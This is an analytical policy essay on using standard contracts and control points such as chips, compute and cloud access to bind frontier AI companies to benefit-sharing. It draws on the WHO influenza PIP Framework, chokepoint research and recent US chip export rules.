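# Binding frontier AI companies through standard contracts in an intergovernmental regime

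## How the WHO's influenza contracts bind vaccine makers

Governments could jointly try to bind AI companies by contract, giving a company chips, computing capacity, data or market access only after it promises to share some of what its AI yields. No such regime exists for AI. The closest working model is in public health, where vaccine makers that want samples of certain influenza viruses sign a contract with the World Health Organization (WHO) pledging it part of their output in a pandemic. The question is whether the same arrangement could bind AI companies.

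Benefit-sharing means giving others a share of what a resource or technology yields, as products, access, licences, training or money. In health and in biodiversity law, it is usually one side of a trade. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* (Hampton, 2023) describes a "provider" who gives access to genetic material and a "user" who gives back some of the proceeds, with each side's part depending on the other's. A standard contract repeats this trade with many companies, giving each one that signs the same main terms, set in advance.

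Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They buy specialised chips in very large numbers from a few suppliers, and they rent much of their compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs models) from cloud providers. They also collect or license data, including text, code, images and the judgments of paid human raters, and they sell to customers in markets that governments can open or close. Chips, compute, data and market access are therefore possible control points, where a regime could refuse a company something it needs unless the company has signed a contract. *Operationalizing “One Health” as “One Digital Health” Through a Global Framework*, an article from 2022, proposed extending benefit-sharing to AI, modelled on the biodiversity treaties. But no intergovernmental body today holds chips, compute, data or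 customers as WHO's laboratories hold viruses.

### Why a treaty stops short of companies

A treaty binds the states that join it. Because companies exist under national law, a treaty usually changes what a company must do only once a state has made the treaty's terms part of its own law, by passing a statute or, in some countries, through a constitution that lets courts apply treaties directly. The most important state is the company's home state, whose law governs it and where it usually has its headquarters.

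For a treaty to secure a tenth of the world's pandemic vaccine for poorer countries, each state with a vaccine industry would have to join, pass laws, and then make its factories ship doses abroad while its own population was waiting for them. Manufacturers in a state that stayed out would have no duty under the treaty.

The influenza arrangement is weaker on paper than a treaty. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework on 24 May 2011 under the article of WHO's constitution that covers recommendations. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, class it as a non-treaty instrument and note that even its provisions on sharing viruses mostly use non-mandatory language. The wording on companies is softer still. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza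 viruses* (2011), governments "should urge" manufacturers to reserve some of their pandemic vaccine for developing countries, but manufacturers can refuse.

The binding part of the Framework is a contract in an annex, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2), between WHO and a company or institution that receives virus material from WHO's laboratory network. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* describes the Framework as soft law and its transfer agreements as binding under private law, the ordinary law of agreements between persons and organisations. The manufacturer owes doses because it signed the contract, whether or not its home state has passed a statute on the subject. This approach requires WHO to have something the manufacturer wants enough to sign for.

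### How the virus reaches a manufacturer

WHO has access to viruses through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), a network of laboratories that it coordinates and that has formally operated since 1952. National Influenza Centres collect samples in their own countries and send them to a smaller number of collaborating centres and reference laboratories, which identify new strains and judge how dangerous they are.

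The network's laboratories also prepare candidate vaccine viruses, which are what manufacturers need most. A virus taken directly from a patient often grows poorly in the eggs or cell cultures that vaccine factories use, so laboratories combine it with a strain that grows well or rebuild it from copies of its genes. The manufacturer starts production with the resulting virus. WHO's regulatory laboratories also supply the reagents for measuring a vaccine's strength.

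All of this depends on states sending samples, which they can stop doing. Indonesia withheld its H5N1 bird-flu samples in late 2006 and early 2007 over unequal access to vaccines. The Framework ties the supply of virus to the supply of benefits through a chain of consents:

1. A state that sends virus to a collaborating centre thereby consents to its transfer to outside institutions, on the terms of the standard agreements.
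2. Laboratories inside GISRS work under a separate agreement, SMTA1, which they accept by accepting their role in the network. Under it a laboratory may pass material outside only if the recipient has concluded an SMTA2.
3. The outside recipient signs with WHO and chooses what it will give in return.

WHO tracks each transfer in a public online register, the Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, every shipment also carries a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA2 in exchange for using the virus. Recipients are supposed to sign before they receive the virus, so the notice suggests that some shipments arrive before the contract is signed. The order matters to WHO because a manufacturer that already has the virus has less reason to agree to expensive terms.

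Companies can also obtain influenza viruses without signing an SMTA2. The Framework covers only influenza viruses with human pandemic potential, so a company can make seasonal flu vaccine for years without one. And a state may give its virus directly to any company, on whatever terms the two agree, provided that it gives the same material to the WHO network as a priority.

### The contract, article by article

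Article 1 of the four-page model SMTA2 names the parties as "WHO and Recipient". No state is a party, not even the country where the virus was found or the manufacturer's home state. The company therefore makes its promises to WHO, which would decide where the doses go.

A footnote to Article 1 defines recipients as all entities, including drug companies and universities, that receive the virus material from GISRS. This definition did not cover a manufacturer that had a contractor handle the virus on its behalf, so the Assembly changed the wording in 2019. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reported that a manufacturer must now sign its own SMTA2 if it arranges for a recipient or a GISRS laboratory to use the material for its products.

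Article 2 limits the contract to "PIP biological materials," all of which are physical: patient specimens, the viruses themselves, modified viruses that GISRS laboratories have made from them, and certain genetic material extracted from them.

Under Article 4, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments, which cover vaccines, antivirals and licences to manufacturers in developing countries. The two that have mattered in practice are donating at least 10% of the company's "real time pandemic vaccine production" to WHO and reserving at least 10% for WHO to buy at affordable prices.

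"Real time" means that WHO gets a share of the doses as they leave the factory, not from a stock stored beforehand. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* calls the sum of these pledges a virtual stockpile, one that turns into vaccine only once a pandemic is under way. The last time buyers competed for pandemic vaccine, those without early orders had to wait for whatever the richer buyers left. A share of current production gives WHO doses from the start, at least on paper.

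The figure of "at least 10%" is an opening position for negotiations with each company. A footnote allows a range of 5 to 20%, "recognizing that flexibility is important in negotiating with all manufacturers".

Article 4.4, the onward-transfer clause, allows a recipient to pass the virus only to someone who has concluded a transfer agreement with WHO, and requires it to report the transfer. Without this rule, a single signatory, perhaps a university that had promised very little, could supply every manufacturer that preferred not to sign. Signatories may exchange material freely among themselves, which makes signing slightly more attractive. In exceptional circumstances, WHO's Director-General may let a recipient that has not signed receive the virus, while asking it to sign.

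Under Article 5, disputes that the parties cannot settle by negotiation go to binding arbitration "on conditions that are mutually agreed by the parties", with private arbitrators deciding the case instead of a court. Laboratories inside GISRS face a weaker process under SMTA1, where a dispute ends with the Director-General, who may make recommendations.

Disputes go to arbitration rather than a court because WHO keeps the legal immunities of a United Nations agency, and nothing in the contract obliges it to submit to any national law or jurisdiction. This provision is Article 7 in the published Framework but Article 8 in the draft that WHO put before the Assembly in 2011, because the draft skipped a number. A manufacturer that believed WHO had broken the agreement could not expect to take it to a national court, so an arbitral tribunal is the only forum where each side can hold the other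 to the agreement.

Then come the gaps. Eight of the fourteen numbered articles consist of a heading and the words "To be agreed by the parties":

- the obligations of the provider (Article 3)
- liability and indemnity (Article 6)
- use of WHO's name and emblem (Article 8)
- warranties (Article 9)
- duration (Article 10)
- termination (Article 11)
- force majeure, meaning events beyond a party's control that excuse it from performing (Article 12)
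- governing law (Article 13)

The annex that should contain the detailed terms of each commitment is blank too. The model contract does not define an affordable price, and no article names the trigger, the event that turns the promise into a duty to deliver. Much of what determines whether doses would arrive is therefore left to separate talks between WHO and each company. Negotiators of a wider Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system now disagree about how much of the contract states should fix beforehand. WHO (2026) reported on 1 May that its members had agreed to extend those negotiations.

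SMTA2 is thus only partly a standard contract. Every company deals with the same parties, chooses from the same list, and follows the same rule on passing the virus along and the same procedure for disputes, but fills in the rest for itself.

### What WHO has secured

*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls the Framework the first and only functioning global access and benefit-sharing system for public health. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* (2026) reports that the Framework has produced more than 100 signed SMTA2s and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

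The first of those numbers makes the system look stronger than it is, because the vaccine comes from only the fifteen or so manufacturers. An undated and evidently older breakdown on WHO's page about the contracts lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, 2 with makers of other products, and 76 with academic and research institutions. About four in five signatories were therefore academic or research institutions, which the model contract requires only to "consider contributing". WHO counts 29 of them that offered something anyway, mostly training.

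What those manufacturers agreed to is public. Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023) lists the terms of the 14 vaccine contracts then on WHO's website:

| Donated | Reserved at affordable prices | Together | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 10% | China National Biotech Group, Denka Seiken, Glaxo Group, Kitasato Daiichi Sankyo Vaccine, KM Biologics, BIKEN, Serum Institute of India, Sinovac, Takeda |
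| 9% | 1% | 10% | MedImmune |
| 7% | 3% | 10% | Green Cross |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | Government Pharmaceutical Organization (Thailand) |
| 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | Seqirus |
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% | Sanofi Pasteur |

A company that took both vaccine options at their stated rate would commit 20% of its output to WHO. Twelve of the fourteen companies agreed to 10%, usually by donating 8% and reserving 2% for WHO to buy. At those rates, a factory making 40 million doses a month would give WHO 3.2 million and offer it another 800,000 for sale. A 2% reservation is below even the 5% minimum in the footnote, so most of these contracts fit the model text only if the footnote's range applies to the two pledges combined. None of the fourteen chose to license its technology.

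Every listed company pledged between 10 and 15% of its output, so WHO's overall figure of 11% is about what one would expect if the signatories account for nearly all of the world's production. The contracts therefore appear to cover most of the industry, though each company's pledge is modest. Hampton attributes the modest pledges to WHO's bargaining power, which was weaker than the Framework's negotiators had hoped. Knowledge Ecology International says it is weak because companies may be able to get viruses or their genetic sequences elsewhere, and they engage less as the obligations rise.

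The same limit applies to antiviral drugs. In a joint statement to WHO's Executive Board in 2022, the industry federation IFPMA objected that makers of generic antivirals were signing SMTA2s voluntarily, while its own members had to sign to get virus samples. Generic makers probably had a choice because copying an existing drug doesn't require the virus. WHO can ask such a firm to contribute, but has nothing to withhold if it refuses.

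A voluntary arrangement can still raise money. Separately from the contracts, the Framework provides that manufacturers using GISRS will together pay WHO half of the network's running costs each year. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the manufacturers' half was about $28 million. *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, a 2025 article, notes that the payment is not obligatory but that most manufacturers make it. WHO reports collecting $350 million. Fourteen years of full payment from 2012 at the 2010 rate would have raised about $395 million, so the companies seem to have paid most of what WHO asked. But they rely on the network for their ordinary seasonal business, and the payments are small relative to their sales. Their payments are therefore weak evidence that they would willingly provide a tenth of their vaccine in the middle of a pandemic.

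Nobody knows how well the vaccine pledges would work then, because WHO has never had to call on them. The last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the Framework existed. The manufacturers are also unsure about what would trigger the pledges. In the same 2022 statement, IFPMA listed how to declare an influenza pandemic as an open item at WHO.

The contract's other weakness is genetic sequence data, the virus's genetic code stored as a computer file. Companies can download this data without signing anything and increasingly use it in place of a physical sample. But Hampton notes that all the major influenza vaccine makers have already signed, and their contracts stay enforceable even if they later work from sequences alone. The gap is therefore widest for a new company that has never needed a physical sample from WHO.

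## Testing whether a control point is strong enough

WHO could bind influenza vaccine makers because its laboratories held something they wanted. Anyone designing a similar contract for AI companies should check, before drafting any terms, whether the regime would hold something comparable. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Does the company need the thing?
2. Can the regime refuse it to one company while supplying others?
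3. Do the regime's members hold enough of the supply?
4. Does the need recur?
5. Can the members afford to refuse?

Research on economic chokepoints helps to test whether a control point is strong enough. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that money, goods and data tend to flow through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage, which is what a benefit-sharing regime would need. But most of the evidence comes from sanctions and export controls, which states use against adversaries, so it applies less well to a contract that a company signs to stay in business.

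### Influenza viruses as the baseline

**Need.** A vaccine works best when it matches the strain that is spreading, so manufacturers need the current virus early. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* reports that in 2009, WHO's collaborating centres passed the pandemic virus to the laboratories that prepare vaccine strains within days of receiving it. The need for a physical sample is weaker when a genetic sequence will do. Hampton notes that in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers started work from published sequences before they could get samples, though samples remain important for testing.

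The strength of a control point depends more on how long buyers would take to replace the good than on how much of it they use. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, compares medical masks with rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shelves emptied when China curbed exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production, so China's hold over those metals lasts much longer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that buyers may have stocks, and that switching to a new chip may require them to rewrite software and retrain engineers. A designer should therefore ask how long an AI company could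 continue with what it already has, and how long a replacement would take.

**Refusal.** GISRS laboratories send physical material to known recipients, so they can withhold it from a particular company. Since 2019, a manufacturer cannot avoid signing the standard contract by using a contractor. Nobody seems to have reported a case of WHO refusing material to a manufacturer that would not sign, so the threat of refusal is largely untested.

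A government also needs legal power to make companies cut others off. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make financial hubs cut off foreign banks and states. Much of the world's internet traffic also ran through American companies, but there the government could only gather information, because it had no institutions for making those companies cut others off. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, is based near Brussels, but the European Union could use it against others only when its member states agreed unanimously. Each member of an AI regime would need a law that lets it stop sales to a single named company.

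**Share of supply.** *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) says that a party holds a chokepoint if it controls the only channel for something vital, but not if there are several channels. Between these cases, power rises steeply as control becomes nearly complete. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that controlling 95% of an input gives much more power than controlling 85%, because the extra 10% left uncontrolled can be enough for a medium-sized economy to hold out. Fishman's examples of true chokepoints are all close to 90%. The American import market is only about 13% of world imports. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, Brazil and China sold more elsewhere and set records for total exports.

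The test for a contract with companies is whether supply outside the regime could meet the needs of one of them. If members control 90% of an input and each of five developers needs 8% of world output, the remaining 10% could fully supply one developer, but the other four would have to sign or accept a shortage.

Viruses are harder to control than this, because anyone with a suitable laboratory can grow more from a single sample. One state outside the network could in principle supply every manufacturer. The Framework also lets states give their viruses directly to companies, so WHO's answer is weak here.

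**Recurrence.** If a company breaks its promise, the regime can rarely take back what it has already delivered, so its leverage depends on the company needing another delivery that the regime can refuse. Manufacturers need new samples of seasonal influenza viruses every year because the viruses change constantly, but the Framework does not cover seasonal viruses. A manufacturer may go years between needing one pandemic strain and the next.

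**Consequences of refusing.** WHO's laboratories lose no sales when they withhold a virus. But turning a manufacturer away in a pandemic would mean fewer doses for everyone, including the countries that the contracts are supposed to help. WHO can therefore refuse between pandemics, but hardly at all when the doses fall due. This fits the conclusion of *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient* (Rourke, 2019) that in a pandemic the Framework would protect access to viruses but might do less well at delivering vaccines and antivirals.

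China's position in rare earths is much stronger. It earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, but Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium alone would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. American tariffs on Canada gave the United States weaker leverage. Canada sends over 75% of its exports to the United States and has few other outlets, but a 25% tariff would have cost Americans about $700 per household, and Washington exempted most Canadian goods. According to *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a country has a lot of power over another when it can disrupt a supply chain that provides much of the other's wages, while its own wages come from many chains.

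### The participation condition

A company signs only if access is worth more to it than its outside option, the best it can do without signing, by at least the cost of its obligations. Clayton and colleagues build their model on the same limit: a dominant country cannot make a foreign firm accept demands that cost more than losing access would. For a benefit-sharing contract with a trigger, the condition is:

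V − O ≥ S + p × C

V is the company's value with access, and O is the value of its outside option. S is the standing cost, such as reporting and annual fees, which the company bears whether or not the trigger occurs. C is the cost of the duty if the trigger occurs, and p is the probability that it occurs over the life of the contract.

In this invented example, access is worth $10 billion to a company and its outside option is worth $7 billion, so it gains $3 billion from access. Signing carries a standing cost of $0.5 billion and a 20% chance of a duty that would cost $8 billion. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = $2.1 billion, which is less than the gain, so the company signs.

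Now suppose one supplier outside the regime offers nearly the same input, raising the company's outside option to $9 billion. The gain falls to $1 billion and the company refuses, as it would with any outside option above $7.9 billion. To win it back with the other terms unchanged, the regime would have to cut the duty from $8 billion to $2.5 billion. A weak control point can therefore still produce a signed contract, but only one with small obligations. This may partly explain why the influenza manufacturers' pledges are modest.

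The probability in the formula is the company's own estimate. With the original figures, the company signs if it estimates the chance of the trigger at 31% or less. If the contract leaves the trigger vague, as the model SMTA2 does, a cautious company may assume a high chance and refuse a contract it would sign if the trigger were clearly defined.

Only the company knows its outside option well, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate that option in negotiations. A designer would learn more from the company's behaviour than from its claims, such as how much it pays for early delivery and what it did the last time supplies ran short.

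A control point that passes this test is strong enough to get a company to sign the contract, but the company may still not deliver what it promised. When the trigger occurs, the company in the example owes $8 billion to keep an advantage that was worth $3 billion over the whole contract. Without some further penalty, it would do better to default.

### How rivals change the sum

The calculation so far leaves out the company's competitors, but what they do affects both sides of the comparison. The table extends the invented example, with figures in billions of dollars.

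| Situation | Value with access | Outside option | Gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2.1 | Signs |
| One supplier outside the regime | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2.1 | Refuses |
| Every rival has signed | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.1 | Signs |
| One rival stays out and still gets the input | 8.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | Refuses |

If every rival has signed, a company that refuses must compete with better-supplied firms, so its outside option is worth less. The contract also puts no signatory at a disadvantage to another. But a rival that gets the input elsewhere escapes the obligations. It can spend the money it saves on lower prices or more research, and take business from the companies that signed. In the last row, this costs a signatory $1.5 billion, which is enough to make a company refuse to sign.

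Influenza manufacturers may have reasoned this way. Most pledged the same share of output, as one would expect if no company wanted to promise more than its competitors. But WHO could also have produced this pattern by offering every company the same deal.

A company's refusal can also affect the alternative supplier. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the example of the United States pressing firms in a small European country to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The equipment is more useful to each firm when others use it too, so every firm that gives it up worsens the outside options of the rest, and the United States can then demand more of them. Each firm considers only its own costs and ignores this effect on the others.

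Their model assumes many small firms, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Each could see that its orders might keep an alternative chip supplier in business, and might buy from that supplier partly for that reason. Binding companies one at a time is therefore likely to work less well in AI than in the model.

The contract could instead take effect only once companies with a stated share of the market have signed. No company would then have to bear the costs while its rivals waited to sign. The model SMTA2 has no such rule.

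### How targets build substitutes

A company's outside option can improve after it signs. If the outside option in the example started at $7 billion and grew by $0.3 billion a year, the contract would stop being worthwhile after three years.

Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist change in the short to medium term, because a competitor has to persuade many users to move at once. But states that have been hurt by a chokepoint, or fear they will be, start looking for ways around it. When the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips in general.

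Countries that a control doesn't target also build alternatives to it. American sanctions on Russia in 2014 led China to launch its own cross-border payment system the next year, and by Fishman's count it now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is still much smaller than SWIFT, but Fishman thinks China wants it as a backup that could grow quickly in a crisis. Even a backup like this would be a problem for a benefit-sharing regime, because a company needs only a workable alternative to refuse the regime's terms. European governments are already paying for cloud services outside American control, although the United States has not cut off their access.

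How much the regime asks for affects how fast this happens. In the simplest version of their model of payment systems, Clayton and colleagues find that every country cuts itself off from the dominant power's system, and all end up worse off than they would have been without coercion. The dominant power does better if it commits in advance to limit its demands, because others then have less reason to leave. A standard contract can serve as this commitment if it caps what the regime may ask and members cannot easily raise the cap later. On this view, starting with light terms and tightening them every year would be a mistake. Fishman similarly argues that the target of sanctions begins to adapt at the first step, so each later step achieves less.

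A control point's strength also depends on the regime's membership, especially whether it includes the states that could supply an alternative. After the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose over the next three years. Fishman thinks this happened because the euro, pound and yen looked just as risky, so switching to one of them offered no protection. Farrell and Newman likewise think America's European allies are better placed than its adversaries to build replacements for the networks it controls. An AI regime with ten members, including every state able to make the input, would be stronger than one with a hundred members that left some of those states out.

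### Who holds the input and who wants the benefits

Influenza viruses had an advantage that the five questions don't cover. Some of the countries that supplied the samples also wanted vaccines, so when Indonesia withheld its samples, it did not have to persuade anyone else to act on its behalf. The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) reports the view of WHO's Anne Huvos that negotiations began because poorer countries had lost trust in the system for sharing viruses and vaccines.

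With chips, the countries that would gain most from benefit-sharing mostly have nothing to withhold. Chips are easier to control than viruses, since nobody can grow more from a single chip. But a virus sample costs little to share and one recipient's use of it leaves plenty for others, while an advanced chip is expensive and can go to only one buyer, so refusing a company may cost the seller a sale. The seller would lose little in a shortage, when another buyer would take the chips, but in a glut it would lose the revenue and lobby against the regime.

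Those sellers are private firms. WHO's laboratories must accept the sharing rules to belong to the network, but a chip company has no such relationship with an international body. A state would have to order it to refuse a customer, most likely through export controls. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, observes that states with a near-monopoly over refining the raw materials exercise their power through export licences.

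The states best placed to give such orders already host the leading developers, and they have little reason to make those companies share with others. The United States is the clearest case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. So the existing controls spare the kind of company that a benefit-sharing regime would aim to bind, and restrict some of the countries that might want the benefits. These include Indonesia, which had leverage on bird flu but now depends on American licences for advanced chips.

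Countries without chips may still control something that the home state needs, even if its AI companies don't need it. Clayton and colleagues show that a country can use its hold over one industry to get concessions in another by threatening the government, even when the threat would not hurt the firms whose behaviour it wants to change. For example, a country that refines an important metal could ask the United States to require benefit-sharing from AI companies that never buy the metal. The companies would then sign because their own government told them to.

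## Withholding chips and computing capacity

Chips are the most promising control point for an AI regime, because every frontier AI company needs them in very large numbers and only a few firms can make them. A foundry, or contract chip factory, prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, working from a design by a company such as Nvidia. A packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies it with data quickly. Cloud providers buy many of the finished chips, install them in data centres and rent the capacity to AI developers. Governments could step in at any of these stages, with different results:

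| Stage | Largest suppliers | Main states with jurisdiction | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with about 90% of the market and all of the most advanced machines | Netherlands, United States | New production lines, after some years |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) | Taiwan, South Korea, China, United States | A designer's next chips, within months |
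| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (second quarter of 2026) | South Korea, United States | Finished AI chips, within months |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon for their own clouds | United States | Deliveries to a named buyer |
| Cloud capacity | Data centres in the United States about 75%, in China about 15% (2025) | The provider's home state and the state where the data centre stands | Capacity that a developer is already using |

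The table gives no market shares for chip design. They would be misleading because Google and Amazon mostly rent out the chips they design instead of selling them.

### Where the supply chain is narrowest

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that foundries use for the most advanced chips, and it has 90% of the lithography market as a whole (*ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*). The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made machines, because its export rules cover products that depend on American technology. In December 2024, it widened that claim and added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

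Turning customers away has cost ASML little so far. In 2024, 41% of its systems went to China. *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that sales there fell in 2025 because of Dutch and American export rules. ASML's total revenue still rose 15% that year, to €32.7 billion, because other customers wanted more machines.

But a ban on lithography machines is too blunt to bind an AI developer. A foundry uses the same machines to make phone processors and chips for every AI company, and the machines it already owns would keep running. ASML services and upgrades installed machines, so it could withhold maintenance, but this would still punish the foundry and all its customers.

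The fabrication shares come from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). They cover all the chips that foundries make to order, old and new, so they understate the share of AI chip production held by Taiwan's TSMC. TrendForce found that AI processors were keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full, according to JRJ's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). These included graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia sells, and custom AI chips like those cloud companies design for themselves.

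A foundry knows whose design it is making, so it can refuse one designer and serve the rest. The United States already requires foundries to vet their customers. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a foundry to treat an advanced processor as a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance because the US government has approved the designer. TSMC could use a similar check to refuse to make chips designed by Google. It could not single out a developer that relies on Nvidia, because Nvidia places orders for all its customers together.

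Three companies supply almost all HBM. The shares in the table come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix sold $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, so South Korea has more than four-fifths of the supply whichever of them leads. The American company Micron has most of the rest, and it could probably supply one or two large developers if South Korea cut them off.

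The firms with the fewest competitors are thus the furthest from the AI developers. They could bind a named developer only by attaching a condition that their customers pass down the chain. TSMC might make chips only for designers who promise to sell only to cloud providers that rent only to signatories. This condition would work like the onward-transfer clause in SMTA2, but it would have to hold through three or four companies in a row.

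### Refusing a sale and refusing rented compute

Rented compute suits a contract with continuing duties much better than chips do, because the company needs it every month and a cloud provider can withdraw capacity that is already in use. A company that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. Its computing capacity stops growing, but this hurts the company only as competitors pull ahead.

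The difference matters most when a large duty falls due. In the previous section's example, a company owed $8 billion when the trigger occurred and could save money by defaulting. Suppose the company earns $2 billion a month from services that run on rented compute and would need eight months to find other capacity. Losing its compute would cost it up to $16 billion, so delivering would be cheaper. Now suppose the regime can only refuse it new chips, which costs it $0.1 billion in the first month, $0.2 billion in the second and so on. Its total loss would not pass $8 billion until the thirteenth month, and by then the pandemic or other event that triggered the duty might be over.

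Monthly withdrawal is harder in practice than in this example. Cloud contracts often run for years, and a provider that cut off a customer would be in breach unless the contract or a law allowed it. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so these providers would lose part of an investment as well as a customer. Hospitals, schools and businesses that use the developer's models would also lose service. A regime could more easily refuse extra capacity for training new models while leaving the company enough to serve existing users, but this would be a weaker threat.

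Some developers also own their data centres. Google supplies its own compute, so a cloud contract can't be used to cut it off, and Meta has built much of its own capacity. The regime would have to withhold chips from these companies instead.

A developer that lost its American provider would find few alternatives abroad. A 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of these regions and the rest of the world had 52, many of which belonged to American companies. Gomes takes the table's cloud figures from the research group Epoch AI.

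### The American rule of November 2026

American export controls barely restricted rented compute until recently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

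The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and closes much of this gap by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

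Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal benchmark for frontier models. The control therefore covers rentals much too small to train a frontier model.

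Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid:

- A provider cannot split a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.
- If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold after its chips arrive, whoever holds the chips needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.
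- The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American component does not apply.
- Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule leaves out commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. The bureau considers these less dangerous.

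American export controls also cover some chips made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods because their makers used American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau of Industry and Security's decision to keep the worldwide scope of this claim for advanced chips a major development. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so American controls would be much easier to avoid without such a claim.

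The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia and three other countries is a separate part of the same rule. The bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert the chips, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The bureau also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion, and gives foundries fewer ways to show that a foreign designer's chip is not restricted.

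The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced a control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exemption for small orders, up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H200s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the rule was never enforced. A benefit-sharing regime could have added a condition to a worldwide licence. Without such a licence, it would have to start from controls that cover only some countries and customers.

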